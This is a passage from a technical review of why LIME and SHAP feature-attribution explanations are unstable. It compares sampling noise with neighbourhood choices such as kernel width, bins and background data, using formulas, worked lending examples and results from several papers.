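$$\hat c_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,x_{ti}, \qquad \hat c_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,x_{tj}$$

where $r_t$ is the residual for sample $t$ and $x_{ti}$ the value of feature $i$ in that sample. The feature with the larger average (in absolute size) enters. Both averages contain sampling error, so if their true values are close, the error can decide which one wins. When the last place is at stake, the loser's attribution becomes exactly zero. A tiny change in a correlation has then moved a whole coefficient from one feature to another.

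An appendix to *S-LIME* shows the effect of sampling noise with a model simple enough to check by hand. The output is $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$, with independent, normally distributed features and no added noise. The features should enter in the order $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_3$, but with 1,000 samples $x_3$ enters before $x_2$ in about 20 per cent of runs. When the second feature is chosen, the true averages for $x_2$ and $x_3$ differ by 0.05, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.057 if the features are not rescaled. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation is below zero 19 per cent of the time, which is close to the observed rate.

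The package's default for five features, forward selection, also adds features one at a time, so it can confuse two close candidates too.

### A test that chooses the number of samples

The S-LIME algorithm runs LIME with a check at each selection step. Before it accepts the leading candidate, it tests whether a fresh set of samples would probably put the same feature first. Let $s^2$ be the variance, across samples, of the difference between the two products that make up $\hat c_i$ and $\hat c_j$. The leader passes if

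$$\hat c_i - \hat c_j > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2}{n}}$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is the cut-off from the normal distribution for significance level $\alpha$ (1.645 for 5 per cent). The factor of 2 is there because the check compares two runs, the present one and an imagined repeat, and each has its own sampling error.

If the leader fails, the algorithm calculates how many samples would have been enough. Let $Z_{p_n}$ be the observed gap divided by $\sqrt{2s^2/n}$. The next sample size is

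$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p_n}}\right)^2$$

The algorithm then raises the total to $n'$ samples and restarts selection from the first feature. In the three-feature example, a typical run with 1,000 samples has a gap of 0.05 and a $Z_{p_n}$ of about 0.62. The formula gives a sample size of about 7,000, which reduces the chance of the wrong order from 19 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The formula fails when two features are equally important, because the true gap between them is then zero and no number of samples will reliably settle their order. The researchers therefore cap the number of samples. Once a run reaches the cap, the algorithm accepts whichever feature is ahead.

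They measured agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. They computed it for the top one, two, three, four and five features, averaging over all pairs of 20 runs. LIME used 1,000 samples throughout. The table gives the index for the top feature and for the top five.

| Case | Model | S-LIME's sample limit | LIME, first | S-LIME, first | LIME, top five | S-LIME, top five |
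|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, one case | Random forest | 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Breast cancer, one case | Support vector machine | 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Breast cancer, 50 cases | Random forest | 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Sepsis, one patient | LSTM | 100,000 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.0 |
| Sepsis, 50 patients | LSTM | 100,000 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

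For a single feature, the index is 1 if two runs agree and 0 if they don't, so 0.61 means 61 per cent of the pairs of runs agreed. The same two features ranked in the top two in all 20 runs of that case, which implies that 15 runs put one of them first and 5 runs the other. That case was less stable than average, since the mean index over 50 cases was 0.90.

The sepsis model is a recurrent neural network (an LSTM) that predicts sepsis in intensive-care patients from 25 measurements at each of 24 time points. LIME treats these as 600 separate features, so there are many candidates for the five places in an explanation. With at most 100,000 samples, S-LIME chose the same first feature in every run for all 50 patients. LIME with 1,000 samples chose the same first feature in about half the pairs of runs.

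The researchers did not run ordinary LIME with 10,000 or 100,000 samples, so the table does not show how much of the benefit came from the test and how much from the extra samples. This hardly matters for the sampling view, because more samples made the explanations agree either way. The claim in *S-LIME* is also narrower than the sampling view, because the researchers tried to control only sampling variance. They treat the choice of settings and the variability of the model as separate sources of uncertainty that depend on the user's decisions.

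### What theory guarantees for LIME

More samples can cure the instability only if the explanations converge on something. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, proved that they do for the image version of LIME. That version cuts a picture into $d$ patches, or superpixels, and creates each altered copy by keeping every patch with probability one half. It replaces the other patches with their average colour. Let $\hat\beta_n$ be the coefficients from $n$ altered copies. If the model's output never exceeds $M$ in size, there is a fixed vector $\beta^f$ such that

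$$n \gtrsim \max(M, M^2)\,\epsilon^{-2}\,d^{7}\,e^{4/\nu^2}\log\frac{8d}{\eta} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbb{P}\big(\|\hat\beta_n - \beta^f\| \ge \epsilon\big) \le \eta$$

Here $\nu$ sets the kernel width, and $\gtrsim$ hides a numerical constant. With enough samples, the coefficients are within $\epsilon$ of $\beta^f$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. The vector $\beta^f$ is the target explanation $\phi(x)$, and Garreau and Mardaoui give an explicit formula for it. Their proof leaves out feature selection and the small ridge penalty. They describe earlier theorems for LIME on tables and on text as essentially the same result.

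The theorem requires an enormous number of samples. Doubling the number of patches multiplies it by $2^7 = 128$, and narrowing the kernel raises it exponentially, which fits the finding in *GLIME* that narrow kernels give the least consistent explanations. The package's defaults for images are $\nu = 0.25$ and 1,000 samples, and an image has about 100 patches. With that $\nu$ and number of patches, keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95 per cent probability would take roughly $6 \times 10^{44}$ samples for a model with outputs between 0 and 1, even before including the constant.

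In practice, nobody needs that many samples, because the theorem's number is sufficient for any bounded model, and most models are far easier than the worst case. In a test on a handwritten digit, Garreau and Mardaoui explained a simple shape detector five times with 1,000 samples each, and the coefficients were close to the calculated limit. But they call the dependence on $d$ and $\nu$ the main limitation of the result. The theorem shows that LIME converges to a stable answer, but it gives a user with 600 features no practical guidance on how many samples that takes.

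### How fast KernelSHAP converges

KernelSHAP's sampling error is easier to study because exact Shapley values are sometimes available for comparison. *Improving KernelSHAP* estimated the attributions for one person in the census income data 250 times and split the error into bias, the gap between the average estimate and the true value, and variance, the scatter of the estimates around their average. Nearly all of the error was variance. The variance times the number of samples $n$ stayed constant as $n$ increased, so the typical error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and halving it takes four times as many samples.

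The researchers could not prove this rate for KernelSHAP itself, because its formula multiplies two random quantities. They proved it for a modified, unbiased version, but that version needed between 24 and 1,300 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy on their four datasets.

They also proposed a rule for when to stop sampling. A program runs KernelSHAP several times on small batches of $m$ coalitions, measures how much the results vary, and multiplies that variance by $m/n$ to estimate the variance of the full run of $n$ coalitions. It stops when the largest standard deviation among the attributions is below a fraction $t$ (for example, 1 per cent) of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions. The same calculation predicts how many more samples are needed and gives a confidence interval for each attribution.

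Suppose the lender's attributions range from −0.10 to 0.30, so the gap is 0.40 and the 1 per cent rule requires a standard deviation of at most 0.004. If a run with 2,000 coalitions has a standard deviation of 0.01, meeting the rule takes $(0.01/0.004)^2 = 6.25$ times as many coalitions, or 12,500. But the lender's twelve features have only 4,096 coalitions, so evaluating all of them takes less computation and eliminates the sampling error.

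When there are too many features to evaluate every coalition, choosing the coalitions better reduces sampling noise. The simplest improvement is paired sampling, in which the program evaluates each coalition it draws and also the opposite one, with the present and absent features swapped. In the experiments in *Improving KernelSHAP*, KernelSHAP without pairing needed on average about nine times as many samples to reach the same error.

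KernelSHAP draws coalitions in proportion to their regression weights, which Musco and Witter (2024) call a heuristic choice. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, they instead used leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression can influence its result. They proved that the score of a coalition $S$ among $n$ features is $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$, so the program can pick a coalition size at random, with every size equally likely, and then pick a random coalition of that size. With twelve features, KernelSHAP draws single-feature coalitions about 3.3 times as often as six-feature coalitions, while leverage score sampling draws both equally often.

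Musco and Witter prove that roughly $n \log n$ model evaluations are enough for a fixed accuracy, while an exact calculation takes $2^n$. The error bound also depends on a quantity $\gamma$, which measures how badly the best additive fit misses the coalition values. If the features' contributions are purely additive, $\gamma$ is zero and so is the error. The more the features interact, the larger $\gamma$ becomes, and in their experiments the error grew with it. They note that Chen and colleagues later proved guarantees of this type for KernelSHAP itself.

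Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight datasets with tree models, for which a separate algorithm computes exact Shapley values. On the Adult census data, with ten coalitions per feature, the mean squared error as a fraction of the squared length of the true attribution vector was 0.060 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.010 for the optimised version in the SHAP package and 0.004 for leverage sampling. These correspond to typical errors of 24, 10 and 6 per cent of the vector's length. Across the datasets, leverage sampling had roughly half the squared error of the optimised version. The proof does not strictly cover the program tested, which fixes the number of coalitions of each size.

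If one run has an error of 10 per cent, the difference between two independent runs has an error of about 14 per cent. So if a user explains two neighbouring applicants at this budget of ten coalitions per feature, a difference of that size could be noise. The package's default budget is far larger, but slow models push users towards smaller ones.

### Sampling the background data

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, studied the error from drawing the background data at random, which is separate from the error from sampling coalitions. They replaced the random draw with kernel thinning, an algorithm that picks a small subset whose distribution is close to that of the full data. For example, it reduced 20,000 rows to 128 in under a second.

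Experiments on five tabular datasets with neural networks compared explanations computed from small subsets with those computed from the whole validation set, repeating each comparison 33 times. Across SHAP and a related method for global importance, thinning reduced the average error by 20 to 45 per cent compared with random sampling and made the estimates about 50 per cent more stable. On the credit dataset HELOC, KernelSHAP's error fell from 67 to 41 (in rescaled units), and its standard deviation from 15 to 7. Random sampling needed two to three times as many rows to match the accuracy of thinning.

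The error from using a subset of the dataset as the background counts as sampling noise if the user wants the explanation relative to the whole dataset. If the user chose the subset as the reference, the subset is a setting that helps define $\phi(x)$. If the explanations of two neighbours use the same subset, they cannot differ because of separate background draws.

### Credible intervals

Instead of removing the noise, an explainer can report how large it is. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, built versions of LIME and KernelSHAP, called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, that attach a range to every attribution. They treat the model's output for an altered copy as a weighted sum of the features plus an error:

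$$f(z) = \phi^\top z' + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

The linear model may have larger errors on copies with a low weight $\pi_x(z)$. Bayesian regression then gives a probability distribution for each attribution. The distribution is centred on the value that LIME or KernelSHAP would return from the same samples and weights. Its spread gives a 95 per cent credible interval, which contains the attribution with 95 per cent probability under the model's assumptions. If the intervals of two features overlap heavily, their ranking is unreliable.

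To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 altered copies and counted how often they contained the value from 10,000 copies. BayesLIME's intervals contained it 95.5 per cent of the time on the COMPAS data and 96.9 per cent on German Credit, close to the ideal 95. BayesSHAP's intervals were somewhat too narrow, at 87.9 and 89.6 per cent. The reference values came from the same method with more samples, so this test shows that the intervals describe the distance to $\phi(x)$, but not whether $\phi(x)$ describes the model well.

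The same framework predicts how many more copies a user needs. After $S$ initial copies, the additional number for an interval of width $W$ is

$$G = \frac{4 s_S^2}{\bar\pi_S\,\big[W/\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big]^2} - S$$

where $s_S^2$ is the weighted squared error of the linear fit, $\bar\pi_S$ the average weight of the copies and $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$ is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With $s_S^2 = 0.02$, an average weight of 0.5 and a width of 0.02, the total $G + S$ is about 1,500 copies. Halving the width raises it to about 6,100.

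The number of copies needed varied widely between inputs. For images of the handwritten digit 4, with 200 initial copies, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 more at the lowest level of certainty and up to 20,000 at higher levels. No fixed default suits all of these images, because a small number leaves some explanations noisy, while one large enough for the hardest image wastes most of its model evaluations on the others.

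Slack and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the attributions, which shrinks to zero as the number of samples increases, from the error term $\varepsilon$, which converges to the mismatch between the linear fit and the model. If the model curves sharply near the input, even unlimited samples will estimate the attributions precisely without making the linear fit a good description of the model.

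### Repeatable is not the same as accurate

The easiest way to remove run-to-run variation is to fix the random seed, which hides the sampling error without reducing it. In the breast cancer case above, 15 of 20 runs put one feature first and 5 put the other. A user who picks a seed has roughly a one in four chance of getting the less common order, and every rerun will then repeat it. Someone can also try several seeds and report the most convenient explanation. Baniecki and colleagues refer to "random seed/state hacking" and suggest that better samples could reduce it, because seeds matter less when every sample gives nearly the same answer.

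Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, removed the random draws from LIME. Their deterministic version uses real training rows instead of synthetic ones. It clusters the training data by repeatedly merging the most similar groups, finds the training row closest to the new input, and fits a linear regression to all the rows in that row's cluster. They ran DLIME and ordinary LIME ten times on one test case for each of three medical datasets, with a random forest and a neural network. The average Jaccard distance between runs (1 minus the Jaccard index) was zero for DLIME in every case and ranged from 9 to 58 per cent for LIME.

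The zeros were guaranteed, because a procedure without random steps always returns the same list. Zafar and Khan did not measure fidelity, so their experiments don't show whether the explanations match the models. There is reason to doubt that they do, because Zafar and Khan used two clusters for every dataset, so the "local" regression for a patient covers a large part of all patients. The hepatitis data had only 80 usable rows, 64 of them for training, so each cluster had an average of 32 rows for estimating the effects of about twenty features. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that small datasets may reduce accuracy.

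Their method also separates the two senses of instability. Each patient gets the same list every time, but two nearly identical patients can fall on opposite sides of the boundary between the clusters. Their explanations then come from entirely different rows and may differ sharply.

Even the S-LIME results measure agreement between runs, not accuracy, so they can't show whether the algorithm ranked the features correctly. In one experiment the model was a known formula in five features, with the first two appearing only in the term $10\sin(\pi x_1 x_2)$. At a test point with $x_1 = 0.51$ and $x_2 = 0.49$, the S-LIME algorithm chose the same features in the same order in all 20 runs. *S-LIME* gives $x_1$ as the second most important feature at that point, but the slope of the formula there is about 10.9 for $x_1$ and 11.3 for $x_2$.

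### From one input to two

Almost all of this evidence comes from comparing explanations of a single input. It shows that more or better samples bring $\hat\phi(x)$ close to $\phi(x)$, and likewise for a neighbour $x'$. Sampling noise can explain the instability under input changes only if $\phi(x)$ and $\phi(x')$ are also close to each other, which a stable explanation of $x$ doesn't show.

Slack and colleagues tested neighbouring inputs by computing the local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola for LIME, KernelSHAP and their own two versions, with the same number of altered copies of the input for each method. Their versions concentrated on copies whose outputs the current fit predicted with the least certainty. Over 40 test points per dataset, the new versions were 53 per cent more stable on average. If the instability had come entirely from real changes in $\phi$, better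 sampling would have made no difference, so this is the best evidence in these studies that sampling noise inflates the usual measure.

However, in the same experiment, BayesSHAP showed no significant improvement over KernelSHAP on German Credit. Slack and colleagues compared their methods with the standard packages, so other differences between the programs may have contributed to the gain. They also did not report how much instability would remain with unlimited samples. Some must remain in certain cases, since the two applicants in the lending example had clearly different Shapley values even though the program evaluated every coalition.

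Feature selection can cause the same problem for LIME. Suppose the best linear fit near one input has coefficients of 1, 0.75 and 0.70 for three features, and the fit near its neighbour has 1, 0.70 and 0.75. The two sets of coefficients are 0.07 apart in straight-line distance. If the user asks for two features and the selection is always correct, the first explanation is (1, 0.75, 0) and the second is (1, 0, 0.75). These are 1.06 apart, fifteen times as far, and extra samples would only make LIME return each one more consistently.

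## The view that the choice of neighbourhood causes it

More samples bring an explanation closer to its target φ(x), but the explanations of two neighbouring inputs will still differ if their targets are far apart. On the neighbourhood view, the settings of LIME and SHAP often cause this. The user or the package's defaults determine which altered copies of the input to query, how to weight them and what to put in place of an absent feature, and these choices are part of the definition of φ. Some make φ jump where the model does nothing unusual, and others make it reflect the model's behaviour far from the input.

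In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), Yujia Zhang and colleagues distinguished three sources of uncertainty in LIME. The first is the random draw of samples for a single input, and the second is sensitivity to settings such as the number of samples and how far from the input they fall. The third is that explanations can make the same model look sensible on one input and arbitrary on another. For a text classifier with 92 per cent test accuracy, LIME explained one document with relevant words such as "crypto" in every run, and another with words that had little to do with its topic.

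### How far from the input the samples fall

To test the second source, Zhang and colleagues built a dataset whose correct explanations they knew. Its eight features are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. A decision tree uses the first three to sort the inputs into six groups, called leaves. Three features determine the label within each leaf, and these differ from leaf to leaf. (The labelling rule in the paper compares a sum of non-negative numbers with zero, which would give every point the same label, so the data must have followed a slightly different rule.) The team trained a random forest on the data, picked one input from each leaf, ran LIME 100 times on each and kept the top three features.

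LIME drew its samples from a normal distribution around the input, with the same standard deviation as the training data. It mostly picked the three features that the tree uses for sorting. These matter across the whole dataset, but other features decide the label inside a leaf, and LIME largely missed them in three of the six leaves. When the group reduced the standard deviation to a tenth for one of those leaves, LIME picked out the leaf's own three features. The narrower sampling also recovered the local features when a gradient boosting model replaced the random forest, although one of the sorting features still appeared.

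A feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29. At the default width, 95 per cent of samples fall within 0.57 of the input on each feature, more than half the feature's range in either direction. Many samples land in other leaves, so the linear fit describes the model as a whole. At a tenth of the width, most samples stay in the input's own leaf.

The experiment did not compare neighbouring inputs, but it suggests what would happen to two inputs on either side of a leaf boundary. With narrow sampling, their explanations would correctly name different features. With wide sampling, both explanations would name the sorting features, so they would look stable but miss what decides each label. OptiLIME, a method for choosing LIME's kernel width, treats this as a trade-off between stability and faithfulness to the model.

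The paper's example of a trustworthy explanation has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate the COMPAS risk scores and used LIME to explain its predictions for two people whom COMPAS had rated high risk. Over 50 runs, LIME consistently chose the same five features for both: juvenile felony count, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. They took this consistency as a reason to trust the explanations. But wide sampling can produce the same list for two people even if the model treats them differently, so agreement between the lists doesn't show that either is correct.

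### Jumps at the edges of bins

By default, tabular LIME divides each numerical feature into four bins. With unlimited samples, it gives the same explanation for all inputs that fall in the same bins, but its explanations for two inputs on either side of a bin edge can be very different, however close the inputs are. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived an explicit formula for the coefficients in this limit in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*.

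With the package's default weights, and leaving aside feature selection and the small ridge penalty, the target for feature $j$ is a difference between two averages:

$$\phi_j(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[f(z) \mid z_j \text{ in the same bin as } x_j\big] - \mathbb{E}_w\big[f(z) \mid z_j \text{ in another bin}\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}_w$ is the weighted average over the synthetic rows. The formula is this simple because LIME draws each feature separately and multiplies a row's weight by the same factor, $e^{-1/(2w^2)}$, for every feature on which the row differs from the input.

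Suppose the ages in a lender's training data are spread evenly from 20 to 60, so that the bin edges lie at 30, 40 and 50. The model's prediction depends only on age and rises linearly from 0.50 at age 20 to 0.90 at age 60. Its average output in the four bins is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. One applicant is 39.9 years old and another is 40.1.

| | Age 39.9 | Age 40.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.699 | 0.701 |
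| Average output in the applicant's bin | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Average output in the other three bins | 0.717 | 0.683 |
| LIME's target for age | −0.067 | +0.067 |
| Shapley value for age | −0.001 | +0.001 |

A loan officer would read the first explanation as age counting against the applicant and the second as age counting in the applicant's favour. Yet the model is a straight line, the predictions differ by 0.002, and the calculation involves no sampling. Changing the kernel width makes no difference, since the other three bins always get equal weight. Both of LIME's figures correctly compare the model's output in the applicant's age bin with its output in the other bins. The Shapley values, with the whole training set as background data, also change sign, but the shift is tiny because SHAP uses the exact age.

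A jump of this kind inflates the local Lipschitz estimate, as sampling noise does. The attribution changes by 0.133 over 0.2 years, a ratio of 0.67 per year, although the model's slope is 0.01. For ages of 39.99 and 40.01 the ratio is 6.7, and it keeps growing as the two ages approach the edge. A ratio that rises without limit as the distance shrinks is therefore not proof of noise. But noise affects every pair of neighbours, whereas a jump affects only pairs on opposite sides of an edge. If Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola kept the package's binning in their 2018 experiments, their search for the worst neighbour may have found such pairs.

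An input with many features is more likely to cross at least one edge when it changes slightly. Each feature has three edges, so if each of a lender's twelve features shifts by one percentile of the training data, each has about a 3 per cent chance of crossing one. If the features are independent, the chance that at least one crosses an edge is about 31 per cent. In the other 69 per cent of cases, the original and shifted inputs have exactly the same target, and any difference between their explanations is sampling noise.

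In the short workshop paper *Want robust explanations?*, Jobson (2022) also names bin edges as a possible cause of instability where the model's predictions are stable. But Jobson reads Garreau's theoretical work on tabular LIME as showing that LIME's estimates withstand small changes when samples are plentiful, and so looks for the main cause in the model. That reading is right while the input stays within the same bins, because the target doesn't move, but it fails when a small change carries the input across a bin edge.

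Turning the binning off removes the bin edges but can worsen the fit, because bins let a linear model approximate a curve in steps. In an experiment in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), the median $R^2$ of LIME's local fit (the share of variation in the model's output that the fit reproduces) was 0.545 without LIME's own binning and 0.620 with it.

### A coefficient can change sign with the kernel width

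The straight-line model hides the effect of the kernel width because it has no interactions between features. When features interact, the width affects every coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg found that at some widths an important feature can have a coefficient of zero.

Take a model with two features, age and income. Suppose that being in the applicant's age bin raises the prediction by 0.30 among people in the applicant's income bin and lowers it by 0.12 among everyone else. LIME's target for age is

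$$\phi_{\text{age}} = 0.30\,q - 0.12\,(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{1}{1 + 3e^{-1/(2w^2)}}$$

where $q$ is the share of the total weight on rows in the applicant's income bin. A kernel width of 0.5 gives $q = 0.71$ and a coefficient of 0.18. The package's default for two features, 1.06, gives 0.02. At a width of about 1.66 the coefficient is zero, and at 3 it is −0.01. The model and the applicant are the same throughout, and the coefficient changes only because a wider kernel gives more weight to people with other incomes.

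Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, tested the effect of LIME's kernel width on the German credit data, which describe 1,000 borrowers with 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80 per cent of the data and used LIME to explain its predictions on the rest at two widths. The first width was the median distance between pairs of data points, a common rule of thumb, and the second was half that. Many coefficients differed considerably between the two widths, and 20 per cent of them changed sign.

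The 20 per cent probably overstates the effect of the width. Amoukou and Brunel did not explain the same borrowers twice at one width, so some of the changes may be sampling noise. With 20 features, many coefficients are also likely to be close to zero, so a slight change can flip their signs. The effect is still a practical problem because there is no agreed way to choose the width. As they note, nobody knows the true local importance of the features in real applications, so a width can't be checked against it.

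Another of their experiments has a different explanation, most likely sampling error. They applied LIME to an artificial model and found non-zero coefficients for two features whose coefficients are zero in the model as printed. By the formula above, default LIME with unlimited samples gives such features exactly zero, because they affect neither average.

### LIME without bins

Does LIME's instability remain if the neighbourhood moves smoothly with the input? Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a simplified version called C-LIME. It draws samples from a normal distribution centred on the input with standard deviation σ, gives them all equal weight and fits a linear model without bins, penalty or feature selection. They proved that its target is the average gradient of the model over the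 same distribution:

$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{N}(x,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(a)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how steeply the output rises with each feature. SmoothGrad, a method for neural networks, estimates the average gradient around an input by averaging gradients over noisy copies of it.

Their main result on stability is a limit on how fast φ can change. If the length of the gradient never exceeds $\nabla f_{\max}$, then φ is Lipschitz continuous with

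$$L = \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma}$$

For a model with a maximum gradient of 1, attributions can change by at most 0.5 per unit of distance between inputs at a sampling width of 1, and by at most 5 at a width of 0.1. The attributions of two inputs 0.01 apart can therefore differ by at most 0.005 at the larger width and 0.05 at the smaller one. The limit does not depend on the number of features.

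The constant in this formula is too small. The model $f(x) = |x|$ has slope −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right, so at zero the slopes cancel and φ is 0. As the input moves away from zero, φ changes at a rate of about $0.80/\sigma$, which exceeds the stated limit of $0.5/\sigma$. The proof uses the total variation distance between two distributions at a step that requires twice that distance. With the correction, the limit is $\nabla f_{\max}/\sigma$, or 1 and 10 for the two widths. A neighbourhood ten times narrower still allows changes ten times as steep.

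The theorem shows that LIME's jumps at bin edges come from the bins, not from the linear fit. With a sampling width of 1, two inputs 0.01 apart have almost the same sampling distribution, so their fits must be similar. But the theorem requires a model with a bounded gradient, which excludes decision trees and random forests because their output changes in steps. For a model with a single step of 0.8, such as a jump from 0.10 to 0.90, the closed form for C-LIME still gives a smooth φ. Its steepest rate of change is about $0.19/\sigma^2$, or 0.19 at a width of 1 and 19 at a width of 0.1.

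Agarwal and colleagues tested C-LIME on small neural networks trained on one artificial dataset and two real ones, about company bankruptcies and online shopping. For each test point they generated ten neighbours by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every feature, and recorded the largest difference between the explanations. Averaged over the test points, this difference approached zero as C-LIME drew more samples, so for these models most of the instability was sampling noise. However, the test was easy because the sampling width was 1 and the features in the real datasets had a standard deviation of 1, so each neighbourhood covered much of the dataset.

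On the bankruptcy data, explanations with smaller widths needed fewer samples to become stable, the opposite of what the paper's theory suggests. The theory covers the worst case, while a smooth network is nearly linear over a small area, so any set of samples there gives almost the same fit.

### Why a narrow kernel multiplies the noise

For ordinary LIME, narrowing the neighbourhood has the opposite effect, because LIME draws its samples first and weights them afterwards. The experiments in *GLIME*, by Tan, Tian and Li, used images, for which LIME makes altered copies that keep each patch with probability one half. LIME gives a copy with $k$ patches replaced the weight $e^{-k/\sigma^2}$, where σ is the kernel width. With 20 patches and a width of 0.25, a typical copy has half its patches replaced and a weight of about $10^{-70}$. A copy with one patch replaced has a weight of $10^{-7}$,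 and only about one copy in 50,000 has at most one patch replaced, so almost none of the samples influence the fit.

Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_t w_t\big)^2}{\sum_t w_t^2}$$

With 20 patches and GLIME's formula for the weights, 1,000 copies at a width of 5 give about the same precision as 992 equally weighted copies. At a width of 1 they give the precision of about 21, and at 0.25 only about one copy in a million has a non-negligible weight. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so it is about seven times as large with 21 samples as with 992. The difference between the explanations of two neighbouring inputs is then also about seven times as large, even if their targets are identical. A test such as S-LIME's can reduce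 this error only by increasing the number of samples.

The ridge penalty adds to the problem because it keeps the same strength while the weighted errors shrink towards zero. It therefore dominates the fit and pushes every coefficient towards zero, so the ranking of the patches depends on tiny differences between coefficients. In tests on 100 ImageNet photographs, LIME at a width of 0.25 had an average Jaccard index of about 0.4 between the top 20 patches of different runs, even with over 2,000 samples. Removing the weights made LIME clearly more stable at narrow widths, and removing the penalty helped a little, which supports this account.

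The remedy in *GLIME* is to draw the copies near the input. One version, GLIME-Binomial, has the same target as LIME but keeps each patch with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and gives every copy equal weight. Another, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image. Both gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. For GLIME-Binomial at a width of 0.25, though, this stability may mean little, because the formula gives a chance of about one in nine million of replacing any given patch. Nearly every run would consist of unaltered copies of the original image, and the explanations would agree because they contain no information about the patches. This objection does not apply to GLIME-Gauss.

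The extreme weights also depend on how the program measures distance. The LIME package's image code uses cosine distance by default instead of counting replaced patches. With cosine distance, a copy with half its patches replaced is about 0.29 from the original and has a weight of about 0.50 at a width of 0.25. The mechanism in *GLIME* holds where the weights become tiny, but it doesn't apply to every default installation.

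Weighting can't make distant samples local either. The distance between LIME's copies of ImageNet photographs and the originals was about 0.7 times the length of the original's pixel vector, which is what replacing half of an image with black would produce. The copies also depend on what the program puts in place of a missing patch, and different replacements gave different explanations.

### The background data in SHAP

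SHAP has no kernel width to choose, because the definition of the Shapley value fixes its weights. Its neighbourhood comes from the background data, which supply the values of absent features. The quantity SHAP estimates therefore depends on the background data and on the model's predictions for people quite unlike the applicant.

The two-feature lending model shows how this affects neighbouring inputs. It gives 0.10 to people with both high debt and low income and 0.90 to everyone else, including the two applicants who earn 42,000 and have debt of 40.1 and 39.9 per cent. The table gives their exact Shapley values for several backgrounds, with income first and debt second.

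| Background | Debt 40.1% | Debt 39.9% | Distance between explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, low income, high debt | (0.80, 0) | (0.40, 0.40) | 0.57 |
| One person, low income, low debt | (0.40, −0.40) | (0, 0) | 0.57 |
| One person, high income, either debt level | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| All four combinations | (0.30, −0.10) | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.28 |

The model's prediction jumps at 40 per cent for people on low incomes, but not for people who earn 42,000. The jump affects the explanations only if the background includes people on low incomes. With high earners as the background, the two applicants' predictions equal the reference prediction, so there is no difference to explain. A user could make the explanations perfectly stable by choosing that background, but the explanations would no longer show how the applicants compare with the general population.

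For a linear model, the choice of background doesn't affect the difference between two neighbours' attributions, as long as both are explained with the same background. Each Shapley value is the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's value and its background average, so changing the background shifts both neighbours' attributions by the same amount. The difference changes if a program draws a new background for each explanation. In the age example, the average age of 100 randomly chosen people varies by about 1.15 years from draw to draw. Two independent draws would typically produce attributions about 0.016 apart, eight times the real difference of 0.002 between the applicants aged 39.9 and 40.1.

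Averaging over a background also gives credit to features that have no effect near the input. Amoukou and Brunel show this for a model made of two linear parts. The model uses only features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is zero or less, and only features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input in the first group with independent features, the Shapley value of feature 3 is still $K a_3(x_3 - \mathbb{E}[X_3])$, where $a_3$ is the feature's coefficient, $\mathbb{E}[X_3]$ is its average value and $K$ is proportional to the share of the population in the second group. Working through the orderings shows that $K$ is half of that share, because feature 3 joins before feature 6 in half of all orderings, while feature 6 is still averaged over the background. If the two groups are equally large, feature 3 gets a quarter of the credit it would get if the model always used it.

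They argue that a sound local method should give such a feature a value of zero. A defender of SHAP could answer that its values are meant to explain the difference between one prediction and the average prediction, and feature 3 does affect the average. But a user who reads the values as a description of the model near the input will be misled.

### What to put in place of a missing patch

For images, the equivalent of choosing SHAP's background is choosing how to fill in a hidden patch. LIME fills it with the patch's average colour, which produces pictures unlike any in the classifier's training data. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) compares this with two versions of LIME in which a generative model fills the gap with realistic content. LIME-G uses an older model called DeepFill. LILI, the paper's own method, uses a newer one called LaMa and slightly enlarges the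 hidden area, so that LaMa can't use leftover edges to redraw the object it is supposed to remove.

They began with a photograph of a sticking plaster and tried eight fixed rules for choosing a replacement colour, including black and various averages. LIME did not identify the plaster as the most important patch under any of these rules, whereas LILI did identify it. A better replacement can therefore change the explanation in a way that more samples could not.

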